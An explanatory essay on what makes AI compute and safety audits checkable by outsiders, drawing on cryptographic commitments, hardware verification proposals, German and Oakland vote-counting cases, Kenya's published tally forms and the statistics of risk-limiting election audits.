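# How simple and checkable AI compute and safety audits must be for outsiders to accept them

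## What it takes for an outsider to accept an audit

In an AI audit, somebody outside an AI company examines the company, its models or its computers for people who have to rely on the company's claims. A compute audit covers how much calculation the company's machines did, and for what purpose. A safety audit covers what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. Neither is routine yet. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that in September 2026 executives of six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, signed a voluntary document that includes a promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

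Most of the people who need an audit's result are not present when the auditors do the work. They may be rival governments, regulators, insurers, customers or members of the public. Any of them can reasonably reject a correct audit because they cannot follow the method, repeat the calculation or watch anyone do it.

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. To train it, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights after each batch so that the outputs improve. Compute is the processing power this takes, usually measured in FLOPs. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Totals run to figures like 10^25, or ten million billion billion. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives several reasons why compute is a good thing to check: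 large training runs need large physical installations, nobody can copy a chip the way they copy data or code, and computation comes in measurable amounts. Many properties of the models themselves, by contrast, are hard to verify even for the people who built them.

### One claim, from rule to report

Suppose two countries agree that no company will use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a single model, and a company announces that its latest training run stayed under the limit. Anyone who believes the company is relying on a rule, some evidence, a measurement, a calculation and a report. Cryptographers call the party making a claim the prover and the party checking it the verifier, and those terms are useful here too.

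A rule that limits the number of operations used to train a model is easier to read than to evaluate. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats the number of operations as a proxy for what a model can do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that solid proof that a model took fewer than X operations leaves open whether the limit addresses the danger people were worried about. "A training run" is not a natural unit either, so a developer could split one large run into successive smaller ones, each within the limit, and declare them as unrelated. Better measurement will not persuade someone who objects to the limit itself or to how a run is defined.

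The evidence consists of the company's logs, saved copies of the weights, and lists of the data used. Only the company and the people it invites can see these records, so outsiders may fear that the company will alter them before an inspection. A hash helps with this. It is a short string of digits that a standard formula produces from a file of any length, and changing one character of the file changes the whole string. If the company hands over a hash of its records today, the records stay private, but any later change will show up as a mismatch. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a refinement called a Merkle tree. The company hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. It can then open any single record for inspection and prove that the record was in the original set. With a million records, the proof takes about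 twenty extra hashes.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises a method in which the company regularly saves snapshots of the weights and records which data it used, and the verifier reruns stretches of the training to check whether one snapshot leads to the next. *OVIG* (2026), another proposal for checking training, makes the random choice of stretches only after the company has posted its commitments, so the company cannot know beforehand which stretches will be checked. If 50 stretches out of 1,000 are false, a verifier who reruns 60 at random has less than a 5% chance of missing all the false ones.

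However, a commitment does not show that the records were accurate when they were made. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a scheme for customers of AI companies, the service provider computes the hashes itself. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the record since then, but a rerun is needed to show that the record describes a real computation. Rerunning recorded work also cannot reveal a second training run that the company never recorded.

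Even when the records are genuine, someone has to calculate the number of operations from them, and honest people can disagree about the result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an operator who declares 10^25 FLOP for a run in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because chips often repeat operations to save memory. If the limit were 1.2 × 10^25, that run would pass or fail depending on whether the rule counts repeated operations. A developer can also lie. In an example from *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a developer says that 20 per cent of its data centre does training and the rest does inference (running finished models for users), when the whole data centre is being used for one training run. That understates the training by a factor of five, and ordinary accounting might not catch it. To see the measurement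 for herself, an outsider would have to be at the machines or rely on an instrument installed there. Since the instrument runs software, she would also want what election specialists call software independence, meaning that an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable change in the result.

The calculation is the easiest part to follow. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which special processors attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. Adding up the receipts, back to the random numbers that training starts from, gives the total. Anyone with the receipts could repeat this addition, taking care not to count anything twice. But hardly anyone would have them, because a complete set would probably reveal to a competitor a lot about how the company trains its models.

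*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the leading AI companies in which the company's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. Everyone else would receive a standard summary of the scope, the conclusions and the level of assurance, which is one of four grades the proposal defines. Members of the public would therefore see only the rule and the summary. They could understand the sentence "the run stayed under the limit" but would have no way to tell whether it was true.

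A safety claim goes through the same steps, but the weak step is usually the measurement, because safety can't be counted the way operations can. A typical safety finding, to use an example from Brundage and colleagues, is that testers with three weeks of access found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure such results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. An outsider could watch, repeat and fully understand the tests and still reasonably be unsure what the results imply about the model in use.

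### Three obstacles that can occur separately

A method that is hard to understand, a calculation done in one place, and work done in private are three separate problems, though they tend to occur together in AI and are easy to treat as a single problem of opacity. A club with branches in ten towns that elects its president on paper slips can have any one of these problems without the other two.

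Complexity is the amount of specialist knowledge a person needs to follow a procedure and tell whether it was done properly. An election can be complex even if every branch pins the slips from its vote to the wall for anyone to copy. If the rules transfer fractions of votes between candidates by a formula that only two members can work, nobody is hiding anything and any member may redo the sum at home, but most members cannot judge whether it is right.

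Under the rule that the most votes win, the ten towns could send their slips, uncounted, to head office, where one clerk would mix them together and tally them in front of anyone who wanted to come. The rule is simple and the count is public, but because the computation is central, no branch has its own subtotal, and a member cannot build up the result from a part she checked herself.

Suppose instead that each of the ten branches counts its own slips by the simple rule behind a locked door and then announces the figure. Every member can add the ten figures, but they lack observability because none of them saw the slips.

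Outsiders need both access to the evidence and a formula they can follow. Proposals for AI audits often solve one of these problems by making another worse. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Anyone with the right program can use one to check a result about secret data without seeing the data, but few people outside cryptography could tell whether the proof establishes what the company claims.

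### Trust that is deserved and trust that is given

Even if all three obstacles were removed, people might still not believe the audit, and they do believe audits that suffer from every one of them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill's speech *What makes a Good Auditor?* separates trust, which one party gives or withholds, from trustworthiness, which the other party has or lacks. Supposedly shrewd professionals trusted Bernard Madoff with billions, which he stole. Parents in Britain and Germany refused the MMR vaccine because they wrongly believed it was more dangerous than measles. A procedure for auditing AI deserves trust if it would catch a false claim, and it receives trust if people act on what it finds. Opinion polls measure only whether people give trust. In 2007, 90 per cent of respondents told Ipsos MORI that they trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18 per cent said so of journalists,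 but those figures don't show how truthful either group was.

O'Neill also observes that over twenty or thirty years, institutions submitted to more and more accountability while polls generally showed less and less public trust. She attributes this partly to accountability systems that gave non-experts very little they could use to decide whom to believe. Such a system, she suggests, may lower trust even while it improves conduct. The evidence for this is thin. Two trends over the same decades do not establish a cause, she accepts that real malpractice explains some of the decline, and she is astonished at how little anyone has investigated it. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and a compute audit that gives the public only one sentence in a summary would risk lowering trust in the same way.

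### Who is asking, and whom they can send

A rival state has the hardest job, because it has to assume that the company, and the government behind it, would cheat given the chance. Baker and colleagues divide the job in two. The state must check that the other side has accurately described its declared uses of compute, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. Proving a claim about one training run covers only a small part of this. Because the state may also distrust the monitoring equipment, Baker and colleagues discuss devices that both sides have vetted. Yonadav Shavit, a researcher whose scheme is described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, proposed that the prover and verifier run the checks on a neutral computing cluster they both agree on.

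Regulators are in a stronger position because the law can let them demand documents and punish refusal. But Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to build and keep the necessary expertise. A regulator may also have to defend its decision in court, so it will want records detailed enough for another expert to reconstruct the audit.

An insurer can accept a lot of uncertainty as long as it can price it. It needs information in the same form from many companies so that it can tell the careful ones from the careless. A single claim about one training run is not much use to it, even if the claim is very well verified.

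The public has no access and very little time. Brundage and colleagues cite polling in which Americans favoured evaluation by independent experts over companies assessing themselves, and even over direct government testing. This is in effect a preference for delegated checking, in which people rely on an expert they have chosen, or could choose, to do a check they cannot do themselves.

Everyone delegates some judgments to others. The shopper in O'Neill's speech, who knows little about computers, reasonably relies on the specification, the brand name and the guarantee. An outsider can likewise rely on an expert instead of understanding an audit herself if she has some evidence of the expert's honesty, competence and motives, if the expert saw the necessary evidence, and if a second expert could repeat the check and expose a mistake. Being free to choose the expert matters because it reduces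 the audited company's influence over the result. The arrangements of 2026 do better on access than on choice. OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) and promises them "deep access", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but a sceptic cannot send an assessor of her own.

Delegation may not work at all between rival states. Brundage and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could act as go-betweens for governments that will not open their systems to each other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers building the checks into the chips particularly attractive when the parties cannot find anyone they all trust. The chips must then be checked too, so the Board calls for multilateral auditing of the hardware and software to rule out secret back doors. A lecture text on a University of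 Cambridge website makes the general point that proofs and guarantees remove the need for trust where they exist, but all guarantees are incomplete and "at some point we just have to trust".

### Why not publish everything?

Companies would resist putting their records online for anybody to check, partly for selfish reasons but also for some good ones. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without any of its safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two of the leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen, and detailed security documents would help the next thief. Companies already withhold details of how they think somebody might misuse a model to make chemical or biological weapons. In such fields, even the test questions and answer key may be unsafe to publish. Publishing a test also tends to spoil it, since developers can train the next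 model on the answers. Privacy law and export controls are further obstacles.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust in AI companies. Much of the important information is legitimately confidential, interpreting what is disclosed takes expertise, and a company that chooses what to disclose is in effect assessing itself. They expect the problem to grow, partly because companies may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use, where outsiders who test the public products can't examine them. They propose letting vetted auditors see the confidential information and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors have long done.

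To outsiders, this can look like a request to take audits on faith. Brundage and colleagues themselves report that evaluators have mostly worked under individually negotiated, confidential contracts. Regulators and the public rarely see the terms, and companies have not always named the evaluators. NPR describes unequal power between evaluators and companies, and potential conflicts of interest. Under the proposal, the auditor would certify that the public summary is fair, so readers would have to trust the auditor about both the findings and the summary. Financial auditing, the model for much of this, has never closed the "expectations gap" between the public, who think a clean audit rules out fraud, and auditors, who never promised that it does.

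*Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI has since engaged. This does not refute the paper's argument. The people who know how to do such work are largely the people who do it, and the proposal calls for strict disclosure of conflicts of interest. But the advice that outsiders should rely on experts comes from experts themselves.

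Some of the proposal's remedies would reduce how much outsiders have to take on faith. It recommends standard contract terms, arbitration over what the company may black out, and an oversight body that inspects the auditors' work, with access to unredacted reports at the higher levels of assurance. Each supervisor is another party to trust, but several independent parties are less likely to all be wrong than one is. Claims about compute require more trust than most. Brundage and colleagues expect that at the lower levels of assurance, auditors will probably have to accept claims about compute use without verifying them. Honest and competent auditors could therefore pass a company even if the only evidence that its training run stayed under the limit was the company's own statement.

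## Vote counting by machine in Germany and Alameda County

In September 2005 about two million Germans voted on machines that held the only record of their votes, so the evidence for the result in those polling stations was the machines' own output. An election count has to satisfy more outsiders than almost any audit, including a losing side with strong reason to look for faults. Courts in several countries have had to decide what a voter is entitled to check.

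### Votes that existed only in memory

Towns in five German states used voting machines made by the Dutch company Nedap in the 2005 federal election. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) considered the machines in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009), which describes how they worked. The voter pressed keys under a printed sheet that looked like the official ballot paper, then read her choices on a small display. The machine stored her vote only on a removable memory module. At the end of the day it added up the stored votes and could print the totals.

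The display showed the voter which keys she had pressed, but she could not check whether the same choice had reached the module. A counter at the officials' table went up by one for each voter, so officials and observers could check that the number of votes matched the number of voters. The two numbers would still have matched if the software had moved every tenth vote from one party to another.

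For everything else, the authorities relied on checks before election day. Germany's national measurement institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, tested a sample machine, and the Interior Ministry approved the type. The manufacturer then declared that the machines it delivered were identical to the sample. Each machine could also display checksums (similar to hashes) of its software for comparison with the manufacturer's paperwork. One of the two voters who brought the case objected that the machine's own software calculated these checksums, so altered software could display the expected ones. The ministry refused to publish the test reports, citing Nedap's business secrets.

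The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court about a 2006 study of a closely related Dutch model. According to the club, a person with a little technical knowledge and brief training needed less than five minutes to swap the chip that held the program. The new program could shift votes to a party even if its programmer didn't know in advance where the party would appear on the ballot. The ministry replied that people can rig paper elections too. Nobody produced any sign that tampering had happened in 2005.

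### A test for citizens

The court ruled that using the machines violated the constitution, as did the regulation under which the ministry had approved them. Citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". A printout of the totals is easy to read, but it fails this test because nobody can reliably tell from it whether the totals are right.

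The judges derived the test from the principle that elections are public. An election transfers power from the people to a parliament, and in their view the people must be able to see for themselves that this was done properly. The judges wrote repeatedly of "well-founded trust", which combines two ideas that O'Neill separates: that voters should trust the result, and that their trust should be based on having been able to check it.

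The ministry argued that official testing, seals and secure storage together made up for what the public could not see. The court rejected this because official testing takes place long before the vote, and only specialists can judge whether the testers did it well. For the same reasons, it thought publishing the test reports, or even the source code, would contribute little. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, had pointed out that officials could print the stored votes as ballot papers and count those by hand, but this would only have recounted what the machine had stored, even if it had stored the votes incorrectly.

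The court also rejected accuracy and speed as justifications. A machine that also kept a paper record could prevent counting mistakes just as well, and hand counts already produced a provisional national result within hours.

The court nevertheless let the election stand. It saw no indication that any machine had malfunctioned or been tampered with, so it judged the possible effect on the parliament to be marginal at most. It also gave weight to keeping an elected parliament in office, and noted that the law had been unclear at the time. This is a sensible rule for deciding when to cancel an election, but the lack of any indication of a fault was weak evidence that the machines had worked properly because, as one of the complainants argued, they had removed the means of proving manipulation.

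### The public hand count and its errors

Most German voters in 2005 used paper, and paper is what Germany uses now. Each voter has two votes, one for a local candidate and one for a party list. The Bundeswahlleiterin's *Bundeswahlordnung*, the federal electoral code, sets out the count, and the Bayerisches Landesamt für Statistik, Bavaria's statistics office, turned it into instructions for the volunteers of 2025. It goes roughly like this:

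1. The volunteers empty the ballot box, count the papers and compare the number with the voters ticked off in the register.
2. They sort the papers. If both votes went to the same party, the paper goes on that party's pile. Papers that split the two votes go on a common pile, blank papers on another, and doubtful papers to one side.
3. Two volunteers count each party's pile, one after the other, as a check on each other.
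4. They sort the split papers by party vote and count them, then sort the same papers again by candidate vote and count them again.
5. The whole board votes on each doubtful paper, and its head announces the decision aloud.
6. They add the subtotals, and the head reads out the result.

The count is open to the public, and every board member present must sign the record, according to training material for volunteers from Stadt Hilpoltstein, a Bavarian town. If a member refuses, the record must include the reason. The volunteers then seal the ballots in packets.

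An onlooker needs only to be able to read and count, but people make mistakes when they count. Goggin, Byrne and Gilbert (2012), in *Post-Election Auditing Effects of Procedure and Ballot Type on Manual Counting Accuracy*, asked small groups to count two contests on 120 ballots. Nearly half (46.7 per cent) got the total wrong for at least one of four candidates, and the average error in a candidate's total was 1.4 per cent. Rice University's *Hand counts of votes may cause errors, says new Rice U. study* (2012) reports an error rate of between 0.5 and 1 per cent when one person read each vote aloud, another watched the ballot and two more kept tallies, and as high as 2 per cent when the groups sorted ballots into stacks. The German procedure also uses stacks, but a second person recounts each party's pile.

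In *Learning from Recounts*, Ansolabehere, Burden and colleagues studied errors in real elections by comparing election-night counts in Wisconsin with later recounts, and they compared the results with earlier work on New Hampshire. They added up the differences within each small reporting area, so that an extra vote in one area could not cancel out a missing vote in another.

| Election | Error where officials first counted by hand | Error where scanners counted first |
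|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire, 2000–2004 | 1.98% | 0.95% |
| Wisconsin 2011 | 0.276% | 0.152% |
| Wisconsin 2016, counties that recounted by hand | 0.243% | 0.122% |
| Wisconsin 2016, counties that recounted at least partly by machine | 0.060% | 0.142% |

The last row shows the opposite, but it includes only 41 areas that had counted by hand. Overall, first counts done by hand were wrong about twice as often as those done by scanner. Many of the errors were clerical, such as miscopied figures. Most of them also cancelled out across the state, so the 2011 recount moved the winner's lead by 312 votes out of about 1.5 million.

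Such errors can change the winner of a very close race. Inside Science reports that after the 2012 Iowa Republican caucuses, the party announced that Mitt Romney had won by 8 votes, but a recount of the paper ballots 16 days later put Rick Santorum ahead by 34. Recounts and audits tend to be more accurate than election-night counts because the people doing them have fewer votes to count and more time (Verified Voting, 2023).

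In Germany's February 2025 election, the BSW, a new party led by Sahra Wagenknecht, fell just below the 5 per cent of votes it needed to enter parliament. It received 2,472,947 votes and was 9,529 short, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Bundesverfassungsgericht lehnt BSW-Wahlbeschwerde ab*. The shortfall was about 0.4 per cent of the party's own total, not far above the ordinary error rates in Wisconsin, though nearly all the errors would have had to go against the party to account for the shortfall. Corrections between the provisional and final results had already given it 4,277 more votes, according to taz's *BSW-Eilanträge abgelehnt*. If the BSW had entered parliament, the governing coalition would have had no majority.

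In October 2026, the court that had banned the Nedap machines unanimously refused to order a recount, as ZDFheute's *BSW scheitert mit Beschwerde zu Bundestagswahl* reports. It held that a complainant must point to specific errors even when the result is close, and it took the earlier corrections as a sign that the checks worked. The BSW had submitted statements from 146 voters who said they had voted for the party in districts that recorded no BSW votes. Such a voter can spot a counting error without any expertise, if she remembers her own vote correctly. But the court found that the statements had come too late, and 146 votes would not have been enough anyway.

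The BSW did not accept the ruling. taz's *BSW-Wahlbeschwerde abgelehnt* quotes the party's chair calling it a scandal and Wagenknecht comparing Germany's way of reviewing elections to a banana republic's. Wagenknecht also told reporters that nobody could produce more evidence without access to the ballots. She had a point, because the ballots are the best evidence of a counting error. Anyone may watch a German count, but once the volunteers have sealed the ballots in packets, a doubter needs evidence of error to have them opened.

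### Ranked ballots in Oakland

Alameda County in California, which includes Oakland, uses ranked-choice voting for some local elections. Voters rank the candidates. If nobody has more than half of the first choices, the candidate in last place is eliminated and each of that candidate's ballots goes to the next choice marked on it. This continues until someone has a majority of the ballots that still rank a remaining candidate.

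Suppose that Reed, Moss and Hale are running and twelve people vote:

| Ballots | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reed | none |
| 4 | Moss | Hale |
| 1 | Hale | Reed |
| 1 | Hale | Moss |
| 1 | Hale | none |

Reed has 5 first choices, Moss 4 and Hale 3. Hale is eliminated. One of her ballots goes to Reed and one to Moss. The third lists no other candidate, so it is no longer counted. Reed wins 6 to 5.

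Now suppose these people voted at two polling stations. The north station has 3 first choices for Reed, 2 for Hale and 1 for Moss, and the south has 2 for Reed, 3 for Moss and 1 for Hale. If the candidate with the most first choices won, each station could announce its three numbers and anyone could add them. With ranked ballots, the stations can't finish the count separately, because the north would eliminate Moss and the south would eliminate Hale. The second choices on Hale's ballots matter only because she came last overall, and neither station can know that until it has the other's figures.

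In principle, each station could publish how many ballots it received with each possible ranking. But while voters can rank three candidates in 15 ways without skipping a rank, ten candidates and five ranks allow 36,100. It is much easier to combine all the ballot records and have one central program work through the rounds.

The winner can depend on how the program handles a blank first choice. Two more voters leave the first column blank, put Hale second and don't rank Reed or Moss. If the program treats their second choice as a first choice, Hale has 5 votes and Moss has 4. Moss drops out, all four of his ballots go to Hale, and she beats Reed by 9 to 5. If the program instead counts the two new ballots for nobody in the first round, Hale still has only 3 votes, drops out, and Reed wins as before.

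Something very similar happened in the Oakland school board election of November 2022. If a voter marked no first choice, the county's rules called for counting the ballot immediately for the next candidate marked. But someone had set the software wrongly. KTVU's *Registrar's office error results in apparent new winner in Oakland school board* explains that when a voter had marked only a second choice, the system gave no first-choice vote to anyone. Mike Hutchinson therefore appeared to finish last of three, and the county certified Nick Resnick as the winner on 8 December. With the right setting, according to Election Law Blog, Hutchinson was 37 votes ahead of the third candidate, Pecolia Manigo, in the first round. Manigo should have been eliminated instead, and enough of her supporters had ranked Hutchinson next for him to beat Resnick.

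Two outside groups found the mistake using the county's published cast vote records, which list how the scanners read each ballot, without voters' names. FairVote, an organisation that campaigns for ranked-choice voting, and a Californian group with the same aim compared these records with the official result and alerted the registrar, the county's chief election official. In less than a week he had confirmed the error and checked the other ranked-choice contests. ABC7 News quotes his statement that no other result changed. Most voters heard the news from Hutchinson on Facebook, and Oakland North (2023) found that the county's website still showed Resnick in first place a week later.

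The error was found because people outside the county had the data, knew the rule and could apply it independently. Testing the scanners would not have revealed it, since nothing suggests they misread the ballots, and running the official program again with the same setting would have produced the same wrong winner. Few Oakland residents could have done the check themselves, but any of them could have asked someone who could. The groups who did it also had a reason to keep quiet, since the mistake reflected badly on the voting system they promote.

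Local News Matters quotes Resnick's lawyer, who said that the registrar had no authority to run the count again and had done it "in the darkness of night", with no observers. The lawyer was right to object to an unobserved correction, even if the corrected result was accurate. A judge declared Hutchinson the winner on 6 March 2023, four months after the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Oakland Unified School District, California, elections (2022)*.

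### Kenya's polling-station forms

A Kenyan presidential election involves tens of thousands of polling stations, but their totals can be added up because the winner needs a simple majority. At each station, officials count the ballots by hand and write the result on a sheet called Form 34A, which the candidates' agents sign. In 2017 the Supreme Court annulled the presidential election. The electoral commission had declared a winner before receiving all these forms, and it failed to give the court the access to its servers that the judges had ordered. The court found that the commission had not shown how it arrived at its result, but did not find that the losing candidate, Raila Odinga, had won.

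For the next election, in 2022, the commission put the forms on a public website, where anyone could download them. Checking the national total was now tedious but required only addition. The result was close again. The Supreme Court of Kenya records 7,176,141 votes for William Ruto and 6,942,930 for Odinga. Ruto needed more than half of the valid votes and exceeded that threshold by about 70,000.

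Four of the commission's seven members rejected the result. One of their complaints was that the declared percentages added up to 100.01, which they said represented about 142,000 extra votes. Anyone with the four candidates' totals and a calculator could check that the extra 0.01 came from rounding. The 142,000 figure was also wrong, since 0.01 per cent of 14.2 million votes is about 1,400.

Odinga's side made a more serious allegation in court, that hackers had interfered with the forms on their way to the website. The judges could test this because the original sheets still existed. They ordered a scrutiny of 41 disputed forms, which found no significant differences between the website's copies and those delivered to the national counting centre, as UG Standard reports. Nation's *Judges* reports that the forms Odinga's lawyers had submitted as the agents' genuine copies did not match the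 originals, the certified copies or the copies on the website.

The court upheld Ruto's victory. The published forms probably helped the 2022 result survive the kind of legal challenge that had overturned the 2017 result, although two elections are too few to be sure. The forms did not persuade Odinga, who said that he respected the court's opinion but vehemently disagreed with it. In 2023 he led street protests whose demands included opening the commission's servers. The forms were also limited as evidence, because a correct sum of dishonest local counts is still wrong, and only people in the polling station can detect dishonest counts. The forms did not stay online, and according to Justus Kiprono, a judge later upheld the commission's decision to close the website after 90 days.

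### How much the German standard rules out

The Bundesverfassungsgericht accepted some machine counts that a layperson cannot follow, though a strict reading of its test would forbid them. It said that a machine may print each vote on paper for the voter to inspect before she casts it, and that a scanner may count ballot papers that voters have marked themselves. Hardly any voter understands the scanner's program, but she can read the paper, and other people can recount the papers. The method can be as complicated as necessary if people can check the result without relying on it, a condition close to software independence.

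The standard also excludes some machines that leave something to check. The court gave published source code little weight because only specialists can assess it. A mathematical proof that only cryptographers understand, as in Swiss internet voting, might fail for the same reason. The court left open whether other technical methods could qualify.

A ranked count like Oakland's would probably pass because it has paper ballots. The data file that exposed the error would not be enough on its own, since it records only what the scanners read. If they had misread the ballots, FairVote's program would have confirmed the wrong winner. Someone has to compare the file with the paper ballots, or at least a sample of them. Any patient person can carry out the rounds of counting by sorting the ballots into piles.

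Much of the court's reasoning applies to a limit on training compute. Approving a chip or a monitoring program in advance is like testing Nedap's sample machine, because it gives little evidence of what ran later. If only the company's own software wrote the logs, rereading them just repeats what that software recorded, like printing out the memory module. Operations can be added up across data centres, as simple votes are across polling stations, so different outsiders could confirm different parts of a total. But somebody has to bring the records together to decide whether work at several sites belonged to one training run, just as ranked ballots have to be brought together to be counted.

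An AI audit will rarely have an equivalent of the paper ballot, which the voter checks herself and anyone can count later. Members of the public also lack the constitutional claim to check an audit's result that voters have in an election, and an AI company has better reasons for secrecy than Nedap had. The German test is therefore probably too strict for most AI audits. A more realistic standard, based on Alameda, is evidence detailed enough for an expert whom the company did not choose to redo the calculation, with some way to confirm that the evidence is genuine.

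## Election audits that sample paper ballots

Officials can usually check whether a machine count produced the right winner without recounting every ballot. If they have kept the paper ballots safe and the race was not very close, they can draw a few hundred at random and read them by hand. Anyone can watch most of this work, but it takes statistics to explain why so few ballots are enough.

### Checking the result instead of the machine

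The check is possible only if the voting system is software-independent, a term that Rivest and Wack defined in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (2006). Rivest's 2008 paper of the same title turns the definition into a thought experiment in which someone can secretly replace any program in the system with their own. If they could then change the winner without leaving a trace outside the software, the system depends on its software. The Nedap machines fail this test, but a scanner that reads ballot papers marked by voters passes because people can still count the papers. Rivest calls a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct a detected error without rerunning the election, as they can by recounting paper ballots.

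Rivest thinks it is practically impossible to show that a large program contains no serious mistakes, so his advice is to "verify the election results, not the voting system". He doubts that testing can substitute for this. Officials could run a mock election on a few machines during real voting, but an accomplice among the real voters could enter a signal that triggers a malicious program, which would count correctly without it.

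A system is software-independent even if nobody looks at the paper, so someone still has to decide how much of it to check. California has required hand counts in 1 per cent of precincts since 1965. In *Conservative statistical post-election audits* (2008), Philip Stark, a statistician at Berkeley, considers this a reasonable way to catch gross malfunctions. But a fixed percentage is more than necessary in a landslide and may be far too little in a close race. Stark proposed that auditors decide when to stop based on the evidence they have found so far.

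### From the dice to the ballot

In a risk-limiting audit, people read randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that the announced winner won. If they never find it, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the machine's result. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full count when the announced winner actually lost. With a limit of 5 per cent, a wrong result has at least a 95 per cent chance of leading to a full hand count, whether the cause was a bug, hacking or a clerk's mistake. Lindeman and Stark (2012) warn that people sometimes mistake the risk limit for the chance that the final result is wrong. That chance is usually much smaller, because most announced winners did win and the audit does not change correct results.

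Officials first write a manifest, which lists every container of ballots and how many each holds. They have to get these numbers without relying on the voting machines. In one of Lindeman and Stark's examples, three batches hold 230, 312 and 280 ballots, or 822 in all. If the draw produces 254, the auditors open the second batch and take out the 24th ballot.

Ballots must be drawn at random, and onlookers must be able to see that they are. Officials therefore can't choose the ballots themselves or use a commercial spreadsheet whose workings outsiders can't inspect. Even drawing slips of paper from a drum is doubtful, because nobody can confirm that every ballot has exactly one slip. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) describes how Colorado's officials roll a ten-sided die 20 times at a public ceremony. In Merced County, California, in 2011, each of the four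 people in the room contributed two digits, so that one honest person could prevent the others from rigging the draw.

These digits are called the seed. A published formula based on a hash function turns the seed into a list of ballot numbers as long as the auditors need. The same seed always gives the same list, so anybody with a computer can reproduce it. The officials must roll the dice only after the order of the ballots is fixed, because a cheat who knew the list in advance could put ballots that support the false result in those places. OVIG, the proposal for checking training runs, makes its random choice after the company's commitments for the same reason.

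### Six hundred ballots or sixty-five

Suppose the machine count has Reed beating Moss by 55 per cent to 45, and the risk limit is 5 per cent. In a ballot-polling audit, the auditors look only at the paper ballots. They can keep score with a pocket calculator, using a slightly simplified version of Lindeman and Stark's rule. The score starts at 1. They multiply it by 1.1 (twice Reed's reported share) for each Reed vote and by 0.9 (twice Moss's) for each Moss vote. They stop when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit.

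To see why 20 is enough, suppose the race was a tie. Each ballot is then as likely to raise the score by a tenth as to lower it by a tenth. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets a tenth of his money on every toss of a fair coin. His chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, he could end up with more than £1 on average by stopping there, which a fair game does not allow. If Reed actually lost, the coin is weighted against the gambler and his chance is even smaller.

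If Reed really did win by 10 points, the score tends to rise, but slowly. Thirty-two votes for Reed in a row would end the audit at once. More typically, 600 ballots might split 330 to 270, just as the reported result predicts. The score is then 20.2 and the auditors can go home. If the split is 320 to 280, the score is only 2.7 and they have to keep drawing. For a risk limit α and a margin m, the average number of ballots is roughly

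2 ln(1/α) / m² = 2 × 3.0 / 0.01 ≈ 600.

Ottoboni and colleagues note that a sample of this size completes the audit only a bit more than half the time. Officials who want a 90 per cent chance of finishing with the first sample should make it two to four times as large.

Because the formula divides by the square of the margin, auditors need to read about 2,400 ballots in a race won by 5 points and about 60,000 in a race won by 1 point. The number of voters hardly affects the sample size. Barack Obama won California in 2008 with 61.1 per cent of 13.7 million ballots, and Lindeman and Stark calculate that auditors could have confirmed his win at a 10 per cent risk limit by reading about 97 of them.

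A comparison audit needs fewer ballots, but the voting system must have kept a record of how it read each ballot, like the cast vote records in Alameda County. The auditors draw a ballot, read it and check it against its record. Suppose there were 100,000 ballots and Reed's reported lead is 10,000. Recording a vote for Moss as a vote for Reed changes the lead by two, so if Reed did not win, at least 5,000 records, or one in twenty, must be wrong. If one record in twenty is wrong, the chance that 59 randomly drawn ballots all match their records is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5 per cent. The same calculation applies to rerunning random stretches of a training run.

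In practice auditors draw slightly more, to allow for the occasional harmless error. Lindeman and Stark's formula gives 48 ballots for a 10-point margin at a 10 per cent risk limit. At 5 per cent it gives about 62, or 66 with a larger safety allowance, so 65 is a fair round number. These figures assume that every ballot matches the scanner's record. If the scanner missed a faint mark for Moss, the auditors need another 14 ballots. If it recorded a vote for Reed on a ballot that is plainly for Moss, they need another 70, because a working scanner should almost never do that.

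The advantage grows as races get closer. With a 1-point margin, a comparison audit with no discrepancies takes about 650 ballots against polling's 60,000.

### Why the shorter audit is harder to follow

A polling audit makes sense to anyone who has seen an opinion poll. The auditors drew 600 ballots, and Reed led by 60. The comparison audit samples only 65 ballots, and with a true margin of 10 points, Moss would lead in that sample about one time in five. Even then, if all 65 ballots match their records, the auditors rightly confirm Reed's victory. An onlooker who supports Moss and has just seen him lead in the sample may find this hard to accept.

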